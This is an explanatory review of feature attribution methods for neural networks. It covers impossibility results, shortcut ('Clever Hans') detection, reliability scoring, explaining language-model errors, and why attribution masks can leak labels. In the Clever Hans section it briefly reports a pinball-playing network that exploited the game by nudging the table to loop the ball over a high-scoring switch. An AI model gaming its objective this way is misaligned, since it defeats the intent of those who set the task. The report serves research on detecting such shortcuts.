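The general theorem assumes completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baseline data, lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks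 of reasonable size are rich enough. The function g, for instance, needs only two units for inputs above zero: 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.75).

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide whether the output rises or falls near the input. The user may follow any rule, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the lowest probability of deciding "rises" among all the models that rise in the specified way, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of deciding "falls" among all those that fall in the specified way. The theorem is

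specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than guessing does. The functions f and g have the same attribution, so any rule outputs "falls" with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. Guessing reaches both limits, since someone who ignores the model and says "falls" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of functions exist for any two behaviours near the input and any attribution value.

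This result concerns the worst case, and the models people train might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages over simple models. One such model is ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline data that have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

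They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the tests concerned single pixels, and people seldom use an attribution map to decide whether to brighten one pixel.

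The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly distinguishes f from g for sufficiently small changes. All complete methods give the same attribution for both f and g, so they cannot distinguish the two. The theorem therefore does not mean that attribution methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey suggest this when they cite it.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to restrict the class of models. If we know that a model is linear, we can calculate its slopes exactly from its attributions. Weaker restrictions help less. If we know only that the output never falls as t rises, we can rule out g, but a positive attribution could still come from a function that has levelled off before the input. Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting the steepness of the model is not enough either.

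Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the axioms are too restrictive, and propose keeping linearity but dropping completeness. They assign attributions to simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other functions from these. In their two-feature example, the attribution of the first feature is the average output when that feature stays fixed and the other varies. This gives f and g the same attribution, because both depend only on the first feature, so the average equals the output, which is 1 for both. Other choices for the simple functions lead to other methods.

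Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and querying the model directly. To find out whether the output rises near t = 1, we can run both models at t = 1.1, where f gives 1.1 and g gives 0.8. For a group of features, a user can make many random changes and check whether any affects the output. With ten features and a limit on the model's steepness, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach would not work for all the pixels of a photograph at once.

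Queries can also expose a misleading attribution. Infidelity, a measure in Sarpong and Commey's survey, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. For input changes of 0.1 in either direction, the attribution of 1 predicts the change in f's output exactly. For g, it predicts a change of 0.1, but the output changes by 0.2 in the opposite direction, so the infidelity is 0.3² = 0.09.

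A third option is to optimise the attributions for the task, as Matryoshka Attribution does by training its scores to find small circuits. This gives evidence that the scores work for that task, but not that they work for any other.

### Features that carry the same information

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. A ranking is stable if retraining the model with a different random seed doesn't change it, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This is unrelated to the completeness property that concerns the sum of the attributions. The claim covers rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, not by their attributions for one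 input.

If two features are always equal, as in the fairwashing example, one training run may produce a model that uses only x₁, and another a model that uses only x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so no single ranking is faithful to both. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that training can produce such opposing models.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. In this example, the average would give both features equal importance. That is a sensible summary of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it describes neither model correctly. A bank that must explain one model's decision needs to know which feature that model used, even if retraining would change the answer.

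They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also say they checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models. The core result depends only on the assumption about opposing models, while many numerical results also depend on assumptions about how particular models train.

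The paper is dated 22 May 2026 and comes from three independent researchers. Its title page lists no journal or conference, and the Lean check does not replace peer review of the experiments or the interpretation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, fail to reveal. The paper misdescribes it as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear.

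## Can attributions warn that a model or a single prediction is unreliable?

Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts, but attributions may expose one by showing that the classifier uses something it shouldn't. Researchers have also tried to judge whether a single prediction is reliable, for example by checking whether the input's attributions look abnormal.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses with high accuracy. The deep network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left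 corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

The researchers then edited the pictures to confirm what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse", but had almost no effect on the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

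Classifiers like this are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network that played a pinball video game. Its relevance maps did not highlight the flippers, so the researchers looked more closely at the games. The network was nudging the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch forever, although a real pinball machine would have stopped the game.

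### Grouping the maps of many inputs

Most horse photographs had no tag, so someone who looked at only a few maps could easily miss the problem. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps of many inputs into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps:

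1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of interest, such as all the horses, and shrink the maps to speed up the analysis.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. One option is to keep this value only for each map's nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and calculate L = I − D⁻¹S. I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each row of S.
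4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per map, so every map now has a short description of k numbers.
5. Group these descriptions with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and inspect examples from each group.

Suppose two maps highlight the horse and two highlight the tag. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1 and 1. There are two zeros because there are two separate groups. We can choose (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the eigenvectors for the zeros, so both horse maps get the description (1, 0) and both tag maps get (0, 1). Real groups are not perfectly separate, so analysts look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues instead of counting zeros.

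SpRAy found four ways in which the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

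A person still has to decide which groups are a problem. Hurdles, for instance, are reasonable evidence of a horse at a riding event but may mislead the classifier elsewhere. Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few examples break the link between shortcut and label. These weaknesses matter because several correction methods need labels marking which examples contain the shortcut, and SpRAy is one way to get them.

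SpRAy can work better on relevance maps from deeper layers, particularly when two features occupy the same pixels. A digit's colour and shape, for example, overlap completely but may activate different units in deeper layers. When Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros in a dataset red, SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

### Comparing maps with object masks

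If a dataset includes rationales, software can search for suspicious attribution maps without clustering them. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected object masks for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. They sorted the pictures by how well their attribution maps matched the masks, and found background features that the models relied on.

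They also tested this reliance directly, by adding noise to either the object or the background and measuring the accuracy. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and ā their average, then

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. If accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the measure is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which means the model depends more on the object. For pictures of ships and birds, noise in the background often lowered accuracy more than noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues report that the noise tests revealed trends they could not see from the attribution maps alone.

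### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model that someone else trained without task labels. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier learns to use these numbers. If the model relies on a shortcut, that shortcut can spread to many applications.

An unsupervised model predicts no class, so there is no class score to attribute. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) instead explain why a model treats two pictures as similar. They measure similarity as the dot product of the two pictures' representations. Their method, BiLRP, computes a relevance map for each number in each representation, then multiplies the maps to score every pair of regions.

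Suppose the representation is a single number. For one X-ray it is 4, of which the lungs contribute 1 and a printed caption 3. For another it is 3, of which the lungs contribute 1 and the caption 2. The similarity is 4 × 3 = 12, of which the two captions together account for 3 × 2 = 6 and the two pairs of lungs for 1 × 1 = 1.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this kind of problem in PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They used it to build a COVID-19 detector from a large, older collection of chest X-rays with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller collection with both positive and negative cases. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases from the smaller collection. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched positive X-rays partly by the text printed on them. Using BiLRP didn't require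 knowing where each X-ray came from, although anyone who knew could have found the high error rate by testing the two collections separately.

General image models had similar problems. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, judged two garbage trucks similar partly because of a logo in the corner. On fish pictures, all the models trained without labels responded to the people holding the fish and largely ignored the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured accuracy on pictures where these cues no longer helped:

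| Model | Task | Original pictures | Cue no longer helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trucks, with a logo added to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trained with labels | Trucks, with a logo added to every picture | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Fish, only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Fish, only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Fish, only pictures with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

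SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle makes the crops easy to match. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore blame the training method more than the data. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, its accuracy on trucks with added logos rose to 85.0%, which supports their explanation.

They also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a picture by its distance from pictures of faultless products. The attributions showed that much of the score came from very fine detail in the background, so when the researchers switched to better resizing software, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture first restored its performance. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that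 every detector it tested relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### When nobody knows what to look for

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 study led by Julius Adebayo, found that attribution maps could reveal that a model relied on the background but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. People who used the maps to judge whether a model was defective generally failed, and based their decisions mainly on the model's predictions.

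*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested models trained to rely on shortcuts. Attributions were ineffective for detecting a shortcut when the user did not know about it in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't know about the tag or the padding in advance either, but they examined pictures that contained these shortcuts, and both occupied a distinct area unrelated to the object. A blur has no such area, so a map can show that a network responds to the background, but not whether it responds to the background's content or its sharpness. If the inspected pictures don't contain the shortcut, their maps may look normal.

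Attributions can reveal an unknown shortcut if it appears as a separate region in the inputs examined and enough maps show it for someone to notice the pattern. Because attributions can also give false alarms, any suspected shortcut needs a direct test, such as cutting the feature out of the picture or pasting it onto another.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

If a shortcut is missing from a test picture, we can look for it in the training pictures. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep in such a picture, which did not reveal the cause of the error.

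Suppose the sheep score is a + 5p, where a measures how sheep-like the animal is and p is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise. When the square is absent, gradient times input assigns it 5 × 0 = 0. A baseline with p = 1 would instead give it 5 × (0 − 1) = −5, the effect of its absence, but only someone who already suspected that the square mattered would choose that baseline.

Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, first asks which training pictures affect the prediction. During training, each picture pushes the network's weights in a direction that reduces the error on that picture. The method compares the directions for a training picture and a test picture:

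S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

∇L is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. S is positive if a small training step on the training picture would also reduce the loss on the test picture, and negative if it would increase it. The method calculates the gradient of S with respect to the training picture's pixels to show which parts of the picture affect S most. SmoothGrad reduces noise in the resulting map.

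For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were of sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square. In another case, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the most harmful training pictures was of a dalmatian, and another showed a dog and a sheep together, with the dog highlighted.

To test the maps, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each pair, they kept only some of the training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered picture. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores reduced the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was no longer clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

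This is good evidence that the maps identify pixels that matter for the next training step, but weaker evidence about how the network learned its current behaviour, which may depend on much earlier steps. The method also needs access to the training data, and someone must still recognise that a red square is irrelevant to identifying sheep.

### Scoring the reliability of one prediction

Other methods produce a warning for a single input without asking a person to interpret its map. Attribution-based confidence, which Susmit Jha and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks whether a prediction survives changes to the features that influence it most. It replaces feature j with its baseline value with a probability proportional to

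|Aⱼ / xⱼ|

where Aⱼ is the feature's attribution and xⱼ its value. With Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, this ratio is the size of the average gradient along the path, so the method mostly changes the features to which the output is most sensitive. It creates many altered copies in this way and runs the network on each. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label. If 93 of 100 copies do, it is 0.93.

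Jha and colleagues found that this confidence was low on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike the training data, where the networks were also less accurate. The method needs neither the training data nor a second network. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, for instance if a network labels a horse "cow" because of the grass around it.

ML-LOO, which Puyudi Yang and colleagues also introduced in 2019, looks for adversarial examples by measuring how widely the attributions vary. It computes the attributions by occlusion, setting one pixel at a time to zero and measuring the change in the predicted class's probability. For an ordinary picture, the attributions might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005. For an adversarial one, they might be 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. ML-LOO flags a picture as adversarial if the spread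 is too large.

Some attacks produce adversarial examples that the network classifies with high confidence, which makes them harder to detect from the output alone. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of each pixel on units in earlier layers and combined the results. This version outperformed earlier detectors on several image datasets. Detectors of this kind must also withstand attackers who adapt to them. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who knew about AmI, a related detector for face recognition, could evade it.

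GAIA (Jinggang Chen and colleagues, 2023) detects unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a house given to a network that knows only animals. It examines the internal gradients that methods like Grad-CAM use. Many of these gradients tend to be exactly zero for familiar pictures, but fewer are for unfamiliar ones. One version of GAIA checks for this drop in zeros, and another checks for abnormal values in each filter's average gradient.

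A common test of such detectors sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Chen and colleagues reported that, compared with other advanced methods, GAIA reduced this rate by 23% on CIFAR-10 and by 45% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. However, a shortcut that was common in training makes an input look familiar, so a detector like GAIA may not flag that input.

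### Explaining the errors of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find out why language models made particular mistakes. They studied small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks for AI agents.

For each failure, several language models proposed the first wrong token in the answer, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead the model back to a correct answer. They attributed the difference

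logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

to the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far, using AttnLRP. Tokens with positive relevance favour the mistake, and tokens with negative relevance favour the correction.

In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance, so the instruction had not counted against the comma. In a larger model, the word had clearly negative relevance. Giving too little weight to relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

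The method could be applied to only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, because it required a clear wrong token, a replacement that worked and a large enough difference between the two tokens' logits. The usual obstacle was finding a suitable replacement.

Tan and colleagues analyzed 57 usable failures from three of the benchmarks in detail. The attributions of the input tokens gave a clue to the cause in 34 of them (60%). The reported percentages imply about 145 usable failures on those benchmarks, so it is unclear how representative the 57 are. For the other 23, the researchers traced the relevance from layer to layer, which explained some of the failures but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. For example, one model correctly wrote 1.4 as the start of 1.0175²⁰ but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit.

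Whether a map "explains" a mistake is also partly a matter of opinion. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases but only about half of the mathematics and programming cases. Afterward, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases.

A more objective test masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. Across 60 failures, this took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Masking succeeded in every case with AttnLRP and in 96.7% with the gradient. But avoiding one wrong token doesn't guarantee a right answer, and the comparison doesn't show how often masking random tokens would have worked.

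Tan and colleagues also suggest using attributions to monitor training. In larger models and at later stages of training, relevance shifted towards the right token as the mistakes disappeared. This shift alone is limited evidence, because the attributions sum to the logit difference, so their total should become more negative when a model starts to prefer the right token, whatever the reason for the improvement. The more informative result is that the words stating the instruction counted against the mistake in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

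## Does masking an input with its own attributions make a classifier more accurate?

If attributions show which parts of a picture matter to a network, we could fade out the other parts and classify the picture again. Lee and Chang did this in *Attribution Mask* (2021) and raised a classifier's accuracy from 91.5% to as much as 99.9% without retraining it. But they made each mask using the picture's correct label, which wouldn't be available in real use.

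### Removing the biases

Near any given input, a ReLU network reduces to weighted sums plus constants. Lee and Chang find the weights by multiplying those of all the layers together, with the blocked units left out:

f(x) = W·x + Δ

Each row of W is the input gradient of one class's logit. Δ is the combined effect of all the biases. For example, ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 has W = 1 and Δ = −1, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2.

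The gradient contains no information about Δ, which Lee and Chang regard as noise. They therefore train networks without biases and use only operations, such as the ReLU, that add no constant. Under this "no implicit bias" condition, f(x) = W·x. The gradient of such a network is constant from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as gradient times input. DeepLIFT also gives these attributions.

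### From attributions to a mask

Lee and Chang also propose a new attribution method, Gradient times Sign-of-Input (GxSI), which keeps only the sign of each input value:

attribution of feature i = sign(xᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, GxSI (the gradient times the sign of the input) gives attributions of 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 3 and 10. GxSI attributions don't generally add up to the output, even in a network without biases. The sign is needed because the software first subtracts the average colour from each picture, which makes some pixel values negative. A pixel gets a positive attribution if moving it further from the average would raise the class score.

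The next step rescales the attributions A in each colour channel to a mask between 0 and 1:

mask = (A − min A) / (max A − min A)

The mask is made by rescaling the attributions to between 0 and 1, so attributions of −1, 0 and 3, for example, become 0, 0.25 and 1. The software multiplies the picture by the mask. A pixel with a mask value of 0 takes the average colour, but the pixel with an attribution of 0 keeps a quarter of its value. Lee and Chang therefore repeat the process, computing new attributions for the masked picture and masking it again. If the attributions stayed the same, that pixel would keep only a sixteenth of its original value after two rounds.

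They tested the masks on CIFAR-10 with a version of VGG16 that has no biases. Their measure, masked input accuracy, is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly after masking:

| Attribution method | No mask | 1 round | 2 rounds | 19 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 91.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient times input | 91.5% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 51.9% |
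| GxSI | 91.5% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

With GxSI, accuracy reached 99.8% after seven rounds and then fluctuated between 99.8% and 99.9%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 69.8% to 90.2% after twelve rounds.

Gradient times input probably does worse in later rounds because each round shrinks small pixel values relative to large ones. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 1 and 2, and all their gradients are 1. The first mask is 0, 0.5 and 1, which leaves values of 0, 0.5 and 2. A second round leaves 0, 0.125 and 2, so the middle pixel has almost disappeared even though its gradient is the same as the third pixel's. GxSI gives the second and third pixels equal attributions and leaves both unchanged.

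The method fails on networks with biases. When Lee and Chang put the biases back, GxSI masks reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 78.1% after one round and 10.5% after nine. They blame the noise from Δ, but a simpler explanation is that masking shrinks most pixel values. In a network without biases, halving every value halves every logit, so the predicted label stays the same. Biases don't shrink with the input, so the label can change. If the logits are 2x for "cow" and x + 1 for "horse", the label is "cow" at x = 2, by 4 to 3, but "horse" at x = 0.5, by 1.5 to 1. As the pixel values shrink, the biases increasingly determine the label. This would explain the fall to 10.5%, since a network that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label is right 10% of the time.

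### The label inside the mask

An attribution map explains the score of one class, so someone has to choose that class before making a mask. Lee and Chang always choose the correct class.

A classifier with two features and two classes shows why this matters. The weights are w₁ = (1, 0) for class 1 and w₂ = (0, 1) for class 2, and the input is x = (2, 3). The scores are 2 and 3, so the classifier chooses class 2. Gradient times input and GxSI produce the same masks here:

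| Label supplied | Mask | Masked input | Scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | Class 1 |
| Class 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 and 3 | Class 2 |

After masking, the classifier returns whichever label we supply. If we supply class 1, the mask deletes the evidence for class 2. This appears to fix a mistake when class 1 is correct, but the same mask would turn a right answer into a wrong one if class 2 were correct.

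When the correct label is unknown, the mask could be made for the predicted label instead. Lee and Chang report no test of this, but their figures suggest that accuracy would change little. The network already classifies 91.5% of pictures correctly, and for these the predicted label would give the same mask as the true one. Since masking with the true label fails on only about 0.2% of pictures, at least about 91.3% of all pictures would still be classified correctly. On the other 8.5%, the masks would be made for a wrong label. Accuracy could exceed 91.5% only if such masks often led the network to the right label, but in the experiment masks almost always led it to the label they were made for.

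Trying every label doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, the classifier predicts whichever class the mask was made for. If we then choose the class with the highest score after masking, we compare scores of 2 and 3 and choose class 2, as the classifier did without a mask.

Masked input accuracy therefore measures how reliably a mask made for a class makes the network predict that class, which is still useful to know about an attribution method. Guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the class, so its masks should do this poorly, and its score falls to 10.9%. Lee and Chang describe the measure similarly, as showing how much information about the label remains after the backward pass.

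The results for networks of different depths also fit this reading. A seven-layer network classified only 83.3% of the original pictures correctly, but 100.0% after three rounds of masking. The 16-layer network started at 91.5% and reached 99.3%. A supplied label may pass more easily through a shallow network, which would explain why the weakest classifier reached a perfect score so quickly. That result would be surprising if the masks mainly removed distracting background.

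### A second network trained on masked pictures

Lee and Chang then masked every picture in the CIFAR-10 training and test sets and trained networks from scratch on the masked pictures. They used three sets of masks and seven network designs. Accuracy on the masked test pictures ranged from 99.1% to 100.0%, compared with 83.3% to 95.1% for the same designs on ordinary pictures. They summarize the range as 99.7% to 100.0%, which fits only one of the three sets of masks.

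They conclude that masking produces features that any network can easily understand. But the test pictures, like the training pictures, were masked using their true labels, so a new network could learn to recognise the masks. In the two-feature example, the masked inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the network can tell them apart just by detecting which number is zero. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the relevant ones.

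Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a similar code in methods that train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole picture and reveals a few pixels, and a predictor guesses the label from those pixels. The selector can recognise a 7 itself and always reveal one particular pixel for sevens and another for eights, so the predictor learns which pixel stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that one revealed pixel is enough for the predictor to identify the label if the picture determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes. With a penalty for each revealed pixel, the best strategy never reveals more than one.

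One of these methods, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while revealing only one pixel of each picture. Unlike Lee and Chang's masks, L2X doesn't use the correct label of a test picture, so the 96.0% is a valid measure of accuracy. But the selector, which chooses the pixel, is also what classifies the picture, and the revealed pixel explains nothing about the digit.

Jethani and colleagues detect such codes by training a separate evaluator on pictures with a random half of their pixels hidden. Random masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. Its accuracy on the pixels chosen by L2X was 11.4%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. Accuracy on the pixels chosen by REAL-X was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator.

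Retraining a network on the masked pictures would not have revealed the leak in L2X, because the new network could also learn the code. Rong and colleagues designed their ROAD test to reduce this kind of leak.

### How much can a mask improve a prediction?

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied attribution methods that explain one chosen class, including SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They prove three results about predictions from the features with the highest attributions:

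- If the method uses the true label, those features can predict the label better than the complete input does.
- If the method uses only the input, this is impossible on average, assuming that the predictor knows the true probabilities for every subset of features.
- If the method uses the predicted label, the selected features can make that label seem more likely than the complete input justifies.

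Masking produces the first result by hiding the evidence against the label. Jethani and colleagues imagine a discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80%.

The two-feature example illustrates the third result. At (2, 3), the softmax gives class 2 a probability of about 73%. The mask for class 2 changes the input to (0, 3), which raises the probability to about 95%. The prediction is still class 2, but the classifier is more confident because the mask removed the evidence for class 1.

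They then tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. With the true label, many of these methods gave better predictions from a subset of the features than from all of them, on all three datasets. Two methods that ignore the label generally did not. Each did slightly better with a subset on one dataset, and Jethani and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that made the predictions.

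With the predicted label instead of the true one, neither type of method was consistently better. The methods that compare all the class probabilities scored best on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP scored best on the discharge summaries. Using the true label was therefore the clearest source of inflated scores.

A fair test of masking must make the masks without using the labels and otherwise leave the test images unchanged. The software may mask a test image, but only with a procedure it could also apply to a new image whose content is unknown. It would also help to make masks from deliberately wrong labels and count how often the network predicts those labels. Foreground-only training images raise a separate question because people mark the objects in them.

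The second result doesn't rule out a benefit from label-free masks, because it concerns an ideal predictor. A real network can overlook a small detail or rely on a misleading background, and directing it to the right part of the input might then help.

### Masking with Grad-CAM during refinement

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, use Grad-CAM masks to try to protect a small image classifier from adversarial attacks. They first train the classifier on ordinary pictures, then compute Grad-CAM maps and mask the pictures in one of three ways:

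- *Binary:* keep the pixels whose score is above 80% of the map's average, and set the rest to zero.
- *Blurred:* keep the high-scoring regions sharp and blur the rest.
- *Difference:* compare the classifier's map with that of a stronger ResNet-50, and fade out regions that only the classifier highlights.

The third method uses the ResNet-50 to judge which features are reliable. If a region scores 0.9 for the classifier and 0.2 for the ResNet-50, and this is the largest difference in the picture, its mask value is 0.

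Wang and colleagues retrained the classifier on each masked dataset and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM takes one step in the direction that increases the loss, while PGD takes many smaller steps and is usually much harder to resist. They report that blurred masks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest PGD attack from 0% to 9.89%, and present this as a gain in robustness.

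But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. Accuracy also stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% as the attack became ten times stronger, whereas with a partly effective defence it should fall. On CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 1%, accuracy under attack was between 0.7% and 1.2%. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, blurred masks lowered accuracy under the weakest attack from 12.66% to 8.83%. These figures give no evidence that the classifier could recognise attacked pictures.

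The difference masks improved accuracy against FGSM by about 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10. They didn't help against PGD, where accuracy was zero with or without them at every attack strength except the weakest.

Wang and colleagues compare their masks only with the same classifier trained on unmasked pictures, so masking random regions might have produced even the FGSM gains. They also masked the test sets, and they don't say whether the Grad-CAM maps explain the true or the predicted class. If the maps used the true class, the masks could leak the label here too. In practice, the software would have to compute each mask from a picture an attacker might already have altered.

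### Letting a multimodal model zoom in

Multimodal language models can miss small details when they answer questions about pictures. The grad-CROP method in *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) takes the gradient of the model's own decision with respect to the pixels and crops the picture to the region with the largest gradients. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) extends the idea by using attention maps as well as gradients to choose a region to zoom in on. Neither approach needs the correct answer or further training.

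Zooming in enlarges detail the model might have missed, but it can also remove context. *LookWise* (2026) describes a question about which action a road sign prohibits. The correct answer is "speeding", but a crop around the words "SLOW DOWN" led the model to answer "slow down". In the paper's experiments, extra detail helped more when the model was unsure of its first answer, so the method uses the model's initial confidence to decide when to crop.

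### Steering relevance during an answer

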